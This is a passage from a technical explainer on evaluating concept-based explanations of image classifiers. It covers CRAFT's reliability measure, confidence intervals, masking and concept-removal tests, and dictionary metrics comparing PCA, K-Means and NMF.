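Fel and colleagues define reliability in terms of "samples" without specifying which images they mean, and the rest of their paper gives mixed evidence. They describe concept extraction as starting from images that belong to the same class, and the lemon graph shows "lemon samples", which suggests labelled images. So does their remark that the pile concept is not reliable for properly classifying a lemon. But they also write that reliability indicates how diagnostic a concept is for the class, which is closer to precision, because a diagnostic sign makes the class likely when it is present. The misclassified images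 they show beside the graph are also ones the classifier predicted to be lemons.

Fel repeats the definition and the lemon example almost word for word in his thesis, so the thesis does not settle the question. Lens uses predicted images, but neither *LENS Method* nor Serre Lab's description of the project includes a reliability calculation. A website built after the analysis could also have used different images from the analysis itself.

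The available code example does not help either. DEEL, a research team in Toulouse, publishes Xplique, a software library that includes CRAFT. In its example for the class "rabbit", the user passes images and a class number to the extraction function. These could be images labelled as rabbits or images the classifier predicted to be rabbits. The example then estimates importance and displays crops, but does not compute accuracy.

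Labelled images seem the more natural reading of the lemon result, though the evidence is thin. In new work, a researcher can compute both measures and call them recall and precision, which are much less ambiguous terms than "reliability".

#### Precision depends on the other images

Adding more pictures of oranges and tennis balls to the test changes precision on lemons but not recall. If the researcher in the example doubles the number of images from other classes, the concept "pile" should have about 4 false alarms instead of 2. Its precision would fall from 80% (8 in 10) to 67% (8 in 12) with the same classifier and the same lemons. A precision measured on ImageNet, where about one image in a thousand is a lemon, may therefore be wrong for a camera in a fruit-packing plant.

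Researchers who label individual neurons with concepts face a similar problem. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) argues that such work has mostly measured recall and neglected precision. The paper examines a scene-recognition network with 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. One neuron, labelled "skyscraper", is active on 98.7% of pictures of skyscrapers, so the label looks almost perfect if only recall is measured. But the neuron is also active on 70.4% of pictures without a skyscraper.

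The paper reports the false-positive rate instead of precision. This is the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron. For a neuron labelled "buffet", it is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the neuron's highest activation. Precision also depends on how common buffets are, so the paper is wrong to conclude from this rate that when the neuron passes the threshold, the detection of a buffet is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. Suppose 10 images in 1,000 show a buffet. Even if all 10 activate the neuron, so will about 123 of the other 990, and more than 90% of the detections will be wrong. The same mistake is easy to make with a concept's reliability. Even if the classifier answers "lemon" for only 1% of the non-lemon images that contain a pile, most of the piles it calls "lemon" may still be something else.

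### How uncertain a reliability is

The reliability of pile in the first table is based on 20 images. Another 20 lemons in piles could easily have produced 6 or 10 correct answers instead of 8, so the figure of 40% needs an interval. A good choice for small samples is the Wilson interval. For m images with a share p correct, its limits are

(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. This means that if many researchers drew fresh samples and computed their intervals in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

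| Correct answers | Reliability | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 138 of 150 (peel) | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| 27 of 30 (wedge) | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 8 of 20 (pile) | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |

The intervals for pile and wedge do not overlap, so the classifier almost certainly does worse on pile images than on wedge images. There is no good evidence that it does worse on wedge than on peel. If there were only 10 pile images and the classifier got 4 right, even the comparison between pile and wedge would be less secure.

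The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/m), is unsuitable for the kinds of concepts in these tables. With 27 correct answers out of 30, its upper limit is above 100%. With all 5 correct out of 5, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that five correct answers prove the classifier never fails on that concept.

Estimating a rare concept's reliability precisely requires a large class. In a class of 500 images, the recommended minimum in the CRAFT code's instructions, a concept with a prevalence of 10% would be dominant in 50 images, and a reliability of 40% would have an interval from 28% to 54%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points on either side would take about 90 images in which the concept is dominant, and so a class of about 900. For a concept with a prevalence of 2%, the class would have to contain 4,500 images, more than any ImageNet class has.

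#### Looking for the worst concept

An interval for one concept does not account for the way researchers usually look at many concepts and pick out the lowest figure. Suppose a class has ten concepts with 20 images each, and the classifier's true accuracy is 86.5% for all ten. The chance that it classifies 15 or fewer images correctly for any particular concept is about 12%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 73%. A researcher would therefore usually find a concept with a reliability of 75% or less, even though the true accuracy is the same for every concept.

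With ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a list of the least reliable concepts would contain many such accidents. Pile in the invented table would be a very unlikely accident, since 8 correct answers out of 20 are far fewer than an accuracy of 86.5% would produce. For less extreme cases, the simplest remedy is to identify the suspicious concept using one set of images and measure its reliability again on another.

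The interval also treats the groups as fixed, although images with near ties can change groups. If the dictionary changed slightly and two of the correct pile images moved to wedge, the reliability of pile would fall to 6 out of 18, or 33%. If two of the errors moved instead, it would rise to 8 out of 18, or 44%. To include this uncertainty, a researcher can draw a new sample from the images with replacement, extract the dictionary again, match the new concepts to the old ones and recompute the reliability, then repeat this several hundred times. The matching can fail if a concept splits or disappears, and then there is no single reliability to report.

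### Using held-out images

Reliability should come from images that neither the classifier nor the extraction method has used before. The two kinds of reuse cause different problems.

If the classifier was trained on the images, its accuracy on them is probably higher than it would be on new ones. Training pushes the network towards the right answer on those images, including odd ones it could not otherwise have recognised. In the invented class, it might get 14 of 20 pile images right in the training set and only 8 of 20 in a fresh set. A researcher using the training set would report a reliability of 70% and might see no reason to look further.

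If NMF fitted the dictionary to the images, the classifier's answers don't change, but the groups may be peculiar to that sample. With enough concepts, one concept can fit a handful of unusual pictures. Suppose six photographs show the same market stall and the classifier misses five of them. A concept that fits the stall closely would be dominant in those six images and have a reliability of 17%. That figure would mostly reflect those six photographs, not the classifier's general behavior. In new images, the concept might never be dominant, or it might be dominant in different pictures on which the classifier does well.

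Fitting the dictionary V on one set of images and then keeping it fixed avoids both problems. For each new image, the researcher finds the dominant concept as before and records whether the classifier was right. If the concepts are extracted from ImageNet's training images and reliability is measured on its validation images, there are only 50 validation images per class. A concept with a prevalence of 10% would be dominant in about five of them, and 2 correct answers out of 5 give an interval from 12% to 77%. For most concepts in most classes, the validation set is too small to estimate reliability precisely, and a researcher who needs a precise estimate has to collect more images.

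How well the dictionary describes the errors also depends on which images were used to fit NMF. If they were only predicted lemons, as in Lens, the dictionary may poorly reconstruct the lemons that the classifier missed. Using only labelled lemons instead leaves out the oranges that the classifier mistook for lemons. A dictionary for studying both kinds of mistake should probably come from a set that includes both.

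Even a reliability measured on held-out images applies only to similar images. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* reports that a "buffet" neuron had a false-positive rate of 12.4% on pictures from a Google image search but 25.8% on pictures from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. For a pair of neurons labelled "building", the rate fell from 12.3% to 5.2%. The paper reports that rates were lower on ADE20K overall, but someone relying on the Google figure for the "buffet" neuron would have underestimated its false positives on ADE20K.

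### The errors on lemons

Fel and colleagues do not say in their text how many images the 40% reliability for piles in the real lemon class is based on. Peel has a prevalence of 90%, so pile can account for at most about 10% of the class. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, so pile could have at most about 130, which would give an interval from 32% to 49%. If the figure came from the 50 validation images, pile could have had only about five. The classifier probably has trouble with piles of lemons, but how much is unclear.

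If the 40% is a recall, the identity limits its effect, because missing 60% of at most 10% of the images means missing at most 6% of all the lemons. Peel would account for as many errors if its reliability were 93%.

The classifier called an orange a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape. If reliability is a recall, these false alarms don't enter the calculation, since neither picture carries the label "lemon". Peel could then have a reliability close to 100% even if the classifier took every orange for a lemon. Measuring how often peel leads to such false alarms requires its precision.

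These two pictures show how false alarms can happen, but not how often each kind occurs. To measure that, a researcher would collect all the images that the classifier wrongly called lemons and count how often each concept is dominant. Perhaps most of them are oranges with a dominant peel concept, and errors like the cathedral are rare.

The cathedral explanation also calls for some caution, because a lemon dictionary contains only lemon concepts. Every picture has to be described in terms of peel, wedges, piles and green fruit, and one of them will come first whenever any of the scores is positive. The wedge explanation is plausible because the roof does look like a wedge, but it would be more convincing with a check on how much of the logit the concepts account for. At the last layer, this means adding up the importance scores and the constant b and comparing the sum with the real lemon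 logit. If the logit is 9 and the sum is only 3, the explanation is missing most of what made the roof a "lemon", whichever concept comes first.

### Why a low reliability does not identify the cause

Fel and colleagues call a concept reliable if it is "very likely to trigger a correct prediction". The calculation only sorts images into groups and compares their accuracy, so it doesn't establish the causal link that "trigger" implies. If a concept has low reliability, the classifier is often wrong on the images in that concept's group. The concept may have caused those errors, or it may tend to appear in images that are difficult for another reason.

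Suppose the researcher looks again at the 200 lemons and notes whether the fruit is close to the camera or far away:

| Dominant concept | Close | Far away |
|---|---|---|
| Peel | 136 of 142 correct (96%) | 2 of 8 correct (25%) |
| Pile | 4 of 4 correct (100%) | 4 of 16 correct (25%) |

The totals are the same as before, 138 of 150 for peel and 8 of 20 for pile. But the classifier does equally badly on distant pictures whichever concept is dominant, and it does well on close-ups with either. Pile has low reliability because people photograph piles from further away. Training the classifier on more close-ups of piles would help little. The groups in this example are too small to prove that distance is the whole explanation, but they would be enough to make a researcher doubt that the pile shape causes the errors.

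Wrong labels, like those of the tigers in the class "tiger cat", can have the same effect. If some pictures of piled oranges are labeled "lemon", the reliability of the concept "pile" falls when the classifier correctly predicts "orange".

#### Missed lemons

When the classifier misses a lemon, it is odd to blame the dominant concept, because that concept contributed most to the lemon logit and so was the strongest evidence for the right answer. The classifier got the image wrong because another class had a higher logit. Whether the dominant concept contributed to the mistake depends on how it affected that class's logit.

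This example uses two photographs of piled lemons, with invented logits. The classifier labels photograph A "orange" and photograph B "grocery store", which is also an ImageNet class. "Everything else" covers the other concepts and the constant.

| | Lemon | Orange | Grocery store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: from pile | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A: from everything else | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **A: logit** | **3.0** | **3.2** | **1.5** |
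| B: from pile | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| B: from everything else | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| **B: logit** | **3.0** | **2.5** | **3.5** |

In photograph A, pile adds more to the orange logit than to the lemon logit. Without pile, the classifier would answer "lemon", by 1.0 to 0.8, so pile caused the mistake. In photograph B, pile adds more to the lemon logit than to the grocery store logit. Without pile, the classifier would still answer "grocery store", by a larger margin of 2.3 to 1.0, so the mistake comes from something else in the picture, perhaps the shelves. Both photographs lower the reliability of pile by the same amount.

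For false alarms, the dominant concept is more likely to be the cause of the error, because it contributed most to the logit of the wrong answer. When the classifier mistakes an orange for a lemon, peel contributes most to the "lemon" logit. But a concept with a smaller contribution may have decided the result, as wedge did in the earlier comparison of lemon and orange.

In both cases it helps to compute the importance scores for the difference in logit between the predicted class and the correct class. A concept with a large score in favour of the wrong class is a much better candidate for the cause than one that is merely dominant in a group with many errors. For the pile images, this would mean going through the 12 errors one by one, since each may involve a different pair of classes. That is manageable for 12 pictures, and reliability helps by narrowing the search from 200 pictures to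 20.

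## Testing whether a concept is enough on its own

The 40% reliability for piles comes from photographs that also contain the peel, the shelves and everything else, so it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy when a pile is all it has to go on. Measuring that accuracy requires an intervention in which a researcher removes the other concepts, either from the activations or from the image itself, and runs the classifier again. The share of images it then gets right is the concept-alone accuracy.

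### Removing concepts from the activations

In activation space, the test needs only numbers that the researcher already has. Keep the coefficient u_i of the concept, set all the others to zero, and pass the result, u_i v_i, through g. Fel and colleagues remove concepts by zeroing their coefficients when they test importance scores. At the penultimate layer, with w_c and b_c for the weights and the constant of class c, the concept alone gives each class the logit

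logit_c = u_i v_iᵀw_c + b_c

If the correct class has the highest of these logits, the concept is sufficient for that image. To compare concept-alone accuracy fairly with reliability, the researcher should compute both over the images in which the concept is dominant.

Two hypothetical classifiers only distinguish lemons from oranges, and each receives one photograph of a lemon. All the constants are zero, and the concepts reconstruct the activations exactly.

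| | Lemon | Orange | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image: peel | 1.5 | 0.6 | Lemon |
| First image: wedge | 0.2 | 0.1 | Lemon |
| First image: pile | 1.6 | 2.0 | Orange |
| **First image: everything** | **3.3** | **2.7** | **Lemon** |
| Second image: peel | 2.0 | 1.0 | Lemon |
| Second image: pile | 0.4 | 1.8 | Orange |
| **Second image: everything** | **2.4** | **2.8** | **Orange** |

In the first image, pile is dominant because it adds the most to the lemon logit. The classifier correctly answers "lemon", so the image raises the reliability of pile. But pile alone gives "orange", by 2.0 to 1.6, and the answer is right only because peel makes up the difference. In the second image, peel is dominant and would be enough alone, by 2.0 to 1.0. But pile adds so much to the orange logit that the classifier gets the whole image wrong, so the image lowers the reliability of peel. Reliability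 can therefore be higher or lower than concept-alone accuracy.

Dominance compares the concepts within the lemon column, while sufficiency compares the classes within a concept's row. Wedge is therefore sufficient in the first image even though it contributes only 0.2 to "lemon". That is 0.1 more than it contributes to "orange", which is enough when no other concept is present.

The example needs two classifiers because one could not produce both sets of numbers from the same concepts. At the last layer, the coefficient multiplies a concept's effect on every class equally. If pile adds 1.6 to lemon and 2.0 to orange in one image, it adds to them in the same 4 to 5 ratio in every other image. If the constants are zero, the classifier therefore gives the same answer from a concept alone in every image that contains it, and the concept-alone accuracy on a class is either 0% or 100%. From pile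 alone, the classifier might answer "orange" in all 20 of the pile images from the earlier example. Pile would then have a concept-alone accuracy of 0% even though its reliability is 40%, and the 8 correct answers would depend on the other concepts.

Real classifiers add a constant to each logit, so the prediction depends on how strong the concept is. Suppose one unit of peel adds 2.0 to the lemon logit and 1.5 to the orange logit, and the constants are −0.5 for lemon and 0 for orange. If peel has coefficient u, peel alone gives "lemon" only when 2.0u − 0.5 is greater than 1.5u, which means u must be above 1. If 140 of 200 lemons pass that threshold, the concept-alone accuracy of peel for the class is 70%. With more classes, there can also be an upper limit on u. Each logit is a straight line in u, so the lemon logit can be the highest over at most one unbroken range. At this layer, concept-alone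 accuracy is therefore the share of the class's images whose coefficient falls in that range.

A classifier can also get an image right when no single concept is sufficient. Suppose one concept adds 2 to the score for "lemon", 3 to "orange" and nothing to "tennis ball", and another adds 2 to "lemon", nothing to "orange" and 3 to "tennis ball". The first alone gives "orange" and the second alone gives "tennis ball", but together they give "lemon", which scores 4 while the other two score 3 each. If every concept in a class has a low concept-alone accuracy, it may only mean that the classifier identifies the class by a combination of concepts.

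### Removing concepts from the image

In pixel space, the researcher keeps the regions that show the concept, hides the rest, and runs the whole classifier on the result. This is closer to what most people imagine by "with only the peel visible". It also requires a rule for assigning pixels to concepts.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran tests of this kind on ACE, using sets of concepts instead of single ones. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set that is enough to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. In the first lemon image above, peel alone and wedge alone are each a smallest sufficient set. Peel is also the smallest destroying set, because without it the logits are 1.8 for lemon and 2.1 for orange. Removing pile, the dominant concept, does not change the prediction.

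The researchers cut 1,000 ImageNet validation images from 100 classes into segments and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then measured Inception-V3's accuracy as they added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score, using random and reverse orders for comparison. The five most important concepts were enough to bring accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

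Adding concepts in a fixed order may not find the smallest sufficient set. In the first lemon image, adding concepts in order of their contribution to the lemon logit gives "orange" after pile and "lemon" after peel. The result is a set of two, although peel alone would have been enough. 25 concepts form more than 33 million possible sets, so a full search would be impractical for most networks. The ACE result shows that five concepts are usually enough, but fewer might be.

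A second experiment removed the arrangement of the concepts as well. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 such images for each class. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. (The paper gives chance accuracy as 0.001%, but one in 1,000 is 0.1%.) Pieces of zebra skin scattered over a blank background were enough for the network to predict "zebra". This is strong evidence that the network can often recognize a class without the shape of the whole object, but measuring the accuracy for a single concept would require testing one concept at a time.

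#### HU-MCD

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues) presents HU-MCD, a more recent method that accounts more carefully for how the hidden parts affect the network. It builds on MCD, from *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023), in which a concept can consist of several directions instead of one. The mix of directions can vary between images, so the fixed ratio between classes no longer applies.

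HU-MCD cuts up 400 training images per class with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, and keeps segments that cover at least 1% of the image. To obtain the activations of a single segment, it hides the rest of the image inside the network, using a scheme adapted from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022). The masking starts after the first layer, which receives the whole image. In a ResNet50, each value in that layer depends on a window of 7 × 7 pixels, so a narrow band around the segment still affects the result. Grobrügge and colleagues allow this because stricter masking could erase the outline of a small object such as a tyre. If a segment's mask covers more than 25% of the image, they shrink it by the width of the window so that a large piece of background does not reveal the outline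 of the object it surrounds.

Two tests compared HU-MCD, MCD and ACE on 500 validation images, 50 from each of ten ImageNet classes. The deletion test hid the concepts one after another, starting with the most relevant, and the insertion test started from a fully masked image and revealed them in the same order. Tests like these mainly evaluate the importance scores. Both included only concepts present in at least 75% of the images. HU-MCD did best in both tests. On insertion, its lead over MCD narrowed as more concepts appeared, and ACE was close to random.

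The first step of the insertion test reveals only the highest-ranked concept in each image, so the accuracy at that step is close to a concept-alone accuracy. But it averages over different concepts in different images, so it does not measure the accuracy for any particular concept. The comparison between methods is also hard to interpret, because Grobrügge and colleagues do not say clearly whether all three methods used the same masking in the test. They followed the original implementations of ACE and MCD, which hide pixels differently from HU-MCD. Some of HU-MCD's advantage may therefore come from better masking rather than better concepts.

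#### Large concepts

A concept that covers the whole lemon will probably have a high concept-alone accuracy, but we learn little from it about what the classifier uses. Vielhaben and colleagues point out the same problem with removal. Accuracy falls most steeply when one concept covers the entire object, but such a concept is no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. This seems to have happened in their ten-class experiment with PCA and with a version of MCD that forces concepts to be at right angles. Accuracy dropped after the first concept was removed and then stayed level.

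They therefore plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed instead of the number of concepts. The same precaution makes sense for concept-alone accuracy. If the classifier gets 80% of the images right from peel alone with half the picture visible, and 70% from wedge alone with a tenth visible, the wedge result is arguably more impressive.

### What the removal assumes

#### Zero as absence

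Setting a coefficient to zero is meant to remove the concept completely and leave everything else unchanged, but Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that neither is guaranteed. With NMF, a coefficient of zero at least means the concept's vector adds nothing to the reconstruction. But if the extraction method has split peel into two similar concepts, zeroing one leaves the other in place. Using zero is harder to justify with PCA, because PCA software usually subtracts the average activations first, so a coefficient of zero means an average amount of the pattern.

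Colours have the same problem in pixel space. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that blacking out a prairie grouse often made a ResNet50 predict "black grouse", another ImageNet class. Masking an obelisk with grey is no safer, because obelisks are often grey.

#### Concepts that overlap

The extraction method fits all the coefficients together, so the amount of one concept depends on which others are in the dictionary. Suppose a layer has two activations, peel is the vector (1, 1), and wedge is (0, 1). An image with activations (2, 3) contains 2 units of peel and 1 of wedge. Setting wedge to zero leaves (2, 2). If the researcher removes wedge from the dictionary and fits peel again, the best coefficient is 2.5 and the result is (2.5, 2.5). Either result could reasonably count as "peel alone", and the two may give different answers when the constants matter.

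Concepts at right angles to each other would avoid this, since removing one would not change the best coefficients of the others. But Vielhaben and colleagues found that this restriction left only one relevant concept per class. Overlap is even harder to avoid in pixel space. For example, hiding a lemon's peel also hides its yellow colour and often part of its outline.

#### The constant and the residual

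The full logit of class c is the sum of the concepts' contributions, the constant b_c, and the term rᵀw_c, where r is the residual, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Testing pile alone requires choosing how to treat the constant and the residual term. It makes sense to keep the constant, since it is part of the classifier and doesn't depend on the image. If all the coefficients and the residual are zero, the classifier predicts the class with the largest constant, which is a useful baseline to report.

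The residual is harder to handle. Suppose the first lemon image had a residual that added 0.9 to the lemon logit and 0.3 to the orange logit. Pile alone gives "orange", by 2.0 to 1.6. Adding the residual changes the answer to "lemon", by 2.5 to 2.3, but the test is then no longer of pile alone, because the residual could contain anything. MCD treats the residual as a separate concept, made up of all directions at right angles to the extracted concepts, and leaves the constant outside the sum. In Vielhaben and colleagues' example of a police van, this residual concept was the only one that lowered the class's logit.

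It can also be large. They measure how much of a class's weight vector w the concepts cover, with w⊥ for the part outside them:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

The experiments used enough concepts to reach η = 0.5, so half of the squared length of w lay outside all of them. Because this residual is so large, it would be sensible to compute concept-alone accuracy both with and without it, and to trust only conclusions that hold in both cases.

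#### Inputs unlike any the network was trained on

A photograph of a lemon never contains only peel texture, with no shape, lighting or background. If a test keeps only the texture, the resulting activations or masked image may therefore be unlike anything in the training data. Kumar and Ahuja point out that a strongly non-linear network behaves unpredictably on such inputs, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the concept. They also cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations based on those inputs hid the features the model really used.

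Kumar and Ahuja extend this objection to activations. It is weaker at the penultimate layer, because the rest of the network is a weighted sum and therefore predictable. The arithmetic for u_i v_i is exact, but it is unclear how far the result applies to real photographs, since training never tuned the weights for activations with only one concept in them. The objection applies in full if the network is cut at an earlier layer.

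There is direct evidence of the problem in pixel space. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that randomly hiding squares of 16 × 16 pixels makes ResNets more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword". *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of distortion missingness bias and shows that it interferes with debugging.

A classifier can also recognise an object from the shape of the mask that hides it. If a black patch covers a pair of sunglasses and has the same outline, the patch still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the main object in each picture, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each one to the opposite corner. With black or grey masks, a ResNet50 recognised sunglasses from the intact mask much more often than it would if the mask's shape gave no information. The same effect can inflate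 concept-alone accuracy, because the outline of the visible region may identify the lemon even if the peel texture does not.

### More realistic removal and its costs

#### Filling the gaps

The oldest remedy is inpainting, which fills the hidden area with plausible content. Vielhaben and colleagues used a classical algorithm that continues the surrounding pixels into the gap, and judged the results fairly realistic. But they used it only for removing concepts, and avoided testing whether concepts are sufficient because that would need much better inpainting to keep the images realistic. Concept-alone accuracy is the hardest case, since almost the whole picture has to be filled in from one small region.

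A generative model could fill larger gaps, but training one takes a lot of compute, and the model may redraw what the researcher removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout is hidden, where the most likely completion is a dog with a snout. Similarly, a model given only a patch of lemon peel would probably paint the rest of the lemon around it, and a correct classification would then be weak evidence that the peel is enough on its own.

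Another option is to retrain the classifier on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network is not the one that the researcher set out to explain. Ordinary training with grey patches has a similar limitation. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that it made a ResNet50 much more robust to grey masks, but that the network still used the shape of the mask for some classes.

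#### Masking inside the network

Layer masking, the method that HU-MCD adapts, is designed to run the network on only the visible region. Most layers of an image network compute each value from a small window of the previous layer. Near the edge of the visible region, some windows include hidden cells. Balasubramanian and Feizi fill the hidden cells next to the boundary with the average of their visible neighbours, because zeros would create an artificial edge. They continue outwards until the filling is as wide as the window. They then run the layer, mark each result as visible if any part of its window was visible, and repeat at the next layer.

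When random squares of 16 × 16 pixels were hidden from a ResNet50, its accuracy, averaged over every amount of masking from none to all, was 58% with layer masking, 24% with grey squares and 18% with black ones. The advantage of layer masking was much smaller when irregular segments were hidden and the most important ones were hidden last, which is more like a concept-alone test. Accuracy was then 81% with layer masking, 79% with grey and 77% with black. Grey squares in a grid are an especially bad case because they look like a crossword. These averages include many images with little hidden, so they do not show how the methods compare when only one small region is left.

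Layer masking also changes the strength of the concept. Near the end of the network, a ResNet50 normally averages the activations over all positions, but layer masking averages only over the visible ones. If peel fills a quarter of the picture and everything else contributes nothing, this makes the averaged peel activations four times as large. In the example with constants, this could raise a peel coefficient from 0.5 to 2 and change the prediction from "orange" to "lemon". A test in activation space would keep the coefficient at 0.5, so the two versions of concept-alone accuracy can differ even if both work as intended.

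Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of square patches, offer a simpler solution. The researcher can leave out the patches that should be hidden instead of filling them in. Jain and colleagues find that this avoids much of the bias. However, the method works only for this type of network, and concepts do not always follow patch edges.

#### Averaging over realistic images

In principle, a researcher could replace the hidden part with many realistic alternatives and average the classifier's outputs. Kumar and Ahuja describe this as more accurate than setting features to a fixed value, but it requires a lot of computation and a good model of which images are realistic. They conclude that tests based on removal are unreliable and propose SURF, which leaves the input unchanged and measures how well an explanation reproduces the classifier's scores.

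Making the completed images more realistic also makes the test worse at isolating the concept. Most realistic images that contain lemon peel show lemons, so the classifier's average score for "lemon" over such images would be high even if it ignored the peel and used only the shape. Taking the rest of the picture from photographs of other classes would avoid this, but it would produce unrealistic images, such as a bicycle with lemon peel on it.

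### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reliability | How accurate is the classifier on images in which this concept is dominant? |
| Concept-alone accuracy in activation space | How often would this concept's share of the activations give the right answer? |
| Concept-alone accuracy in pixel space | How often is the classifier right when it receives only the regions that show this concept? |
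| Smallest sufficient concepts | How few concepts are enough for the right answer? |
| Smallest destroying concepts | How few concepts have to be removed before the answer is wrong? |

Reliability is the better measure for predicting which lemon photographs the classifier will get wrong, because real photographs contain many concepts at once. To find out whether lemon peel would be enough to make the classifier label another object "lemon", one needs concept-alone accuracy. The activation-space version is the easiest place to start, but a surprising result is worth checking with masked images before relying on it.

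## Judging the extracted concepts by reconstruction, sparsity and stability

Prevalence, reliability and concept-alone accuracy don't show whether the concepts in the dictionary cover most of the activations, or whether the extraction method would find the same concepts in other photographs of lemons. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues proposed five metrics for checking the dictionary itself and used them to compare PCA, K-Means and NMF.

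### The five metrics

The relative ℓ2 error measures how much of the activations the dictionary fails to rebuild. The usual formula is

‖A − UVᵀ‖ / ‖A‖

The reconstruction error is 0 when the dictionary reproduces the activations exactly and 1 when it rebuilds nothing. In the invented St Bernard example, the dictionary reconstructed the activations (1.1, 4.0, 0.9) as (1, 4, 1), an error of about 0.03. If the error is large, the classifier may be using patterns that appear in none of the concepts.

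Sparsity measures how few concepts it takes to describe an image. An explanation is hard to read if all 20 concepts have nonzero coefficients in every photograph. Fel and colleagues define sparsity as ‖u‖₀/k, where ‖u‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients and k is the number of concepts. But their table must show the share of zeros instead, because it marks higher values as better and lists 0.95 for K-Means, which uses one concept per image, and 0.00 for PCA, which uses nearly all of them. The share of zeros for K-Means is 1 − 1/k, so 0.95 implies k was about 20.

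To measure stability, Fel and colleagues extract concepts from several subsets of the data, each with 1,000 images, and compare the resulting dictionaries. The order of the concepts in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first have to pair them up. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total match. Suppose one run gives concepts A and B, another gives C and D, and their cosine similarities are:

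| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Pairing the two closest vectors first would match A with C and B with D, for an average cosine of 0.55. The Hungarian algorithm matches A with D and B with C, for an average of 0.825. Lower values are better in the 2023 table, so the score is presumably one minus the average cosine, which is 0.175 here. A high score means the concepts depend heavily on which photographs the researcher used.

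For the metric labelled "FID", Fel and colleagues compute the 1-Wasserstein distance between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. They use it to detect dictionaries that map varied images to a few points, as K-Means does when it replaces every image with one of 20 cluster centres. FID normally stands for Fréchet inception distance, which researchers use to judge generated images and which compares only the means and covariances of two sets of activations.

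The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is based on the distance from each rebuilt point to the nearest real activations. It detects reconstructions unlike anything that g normally receives. PCA, for example, can produce negative values for activations that are never negative in the network. The score cannot detect a reconstruction that is realistic but wrong, such as a lemon wedge rebuilt as a typical whole lemon.

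### PCA, K-Means and NMF compared

Fel and colleagues applied the three methods to the penultimate layer of three networks and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. Lower is better in every column except the share of zeros.

| Network | Method | Relative ℓ2 | Share of zeros | Stability | "FID" | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | PCA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 2.44 |
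| | K-Means | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.76 |
| | NMF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| ResNet50 | PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| | K-Means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| | NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| MobileNetV2 | PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| | K-Means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| | NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Some of these results follow from the definitions of the methods. PCA had to have the lowest reconstruction error because, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no dictionary of the same size gives a smaller squared error. K-Means had to have the most zeros because it allows only one concept per image. K-Means also has an advantage on the OOD score, since each cluster centre is an average of similar activations and so tends to lie near some of them, but it beats NMF on that score only for EfficientNetV2.

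In *Clustering for Explainability*, Lambert, Soni and colleagues grouped the activation maps within single images and judged the resulting concepts by how compact and well separated their clusters were. K-Means did best among four clustering methods, but it had a similar advantage because it minimizes the spread within clusters, and one of the scores compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them.

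#### Stability and the choice of cosine

Stability is harder to predict. A K-Means centre averages many images, so replacing some of them usually moves it only a little. PCA can be unstable when two directions account for nearly the same amount of variation. For example, if lemons vary about as much in peel as in lighting, many pairs of perpendicular directions fit almost equally well, and a few new photographs can change which pair PCA returns.

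The metric may also put PCA at a disadvantage. A PCA direction v and its opposite −v fit the data equally well, but their cosine is −1. The description of the 2023 metric does not mention a correction for this.

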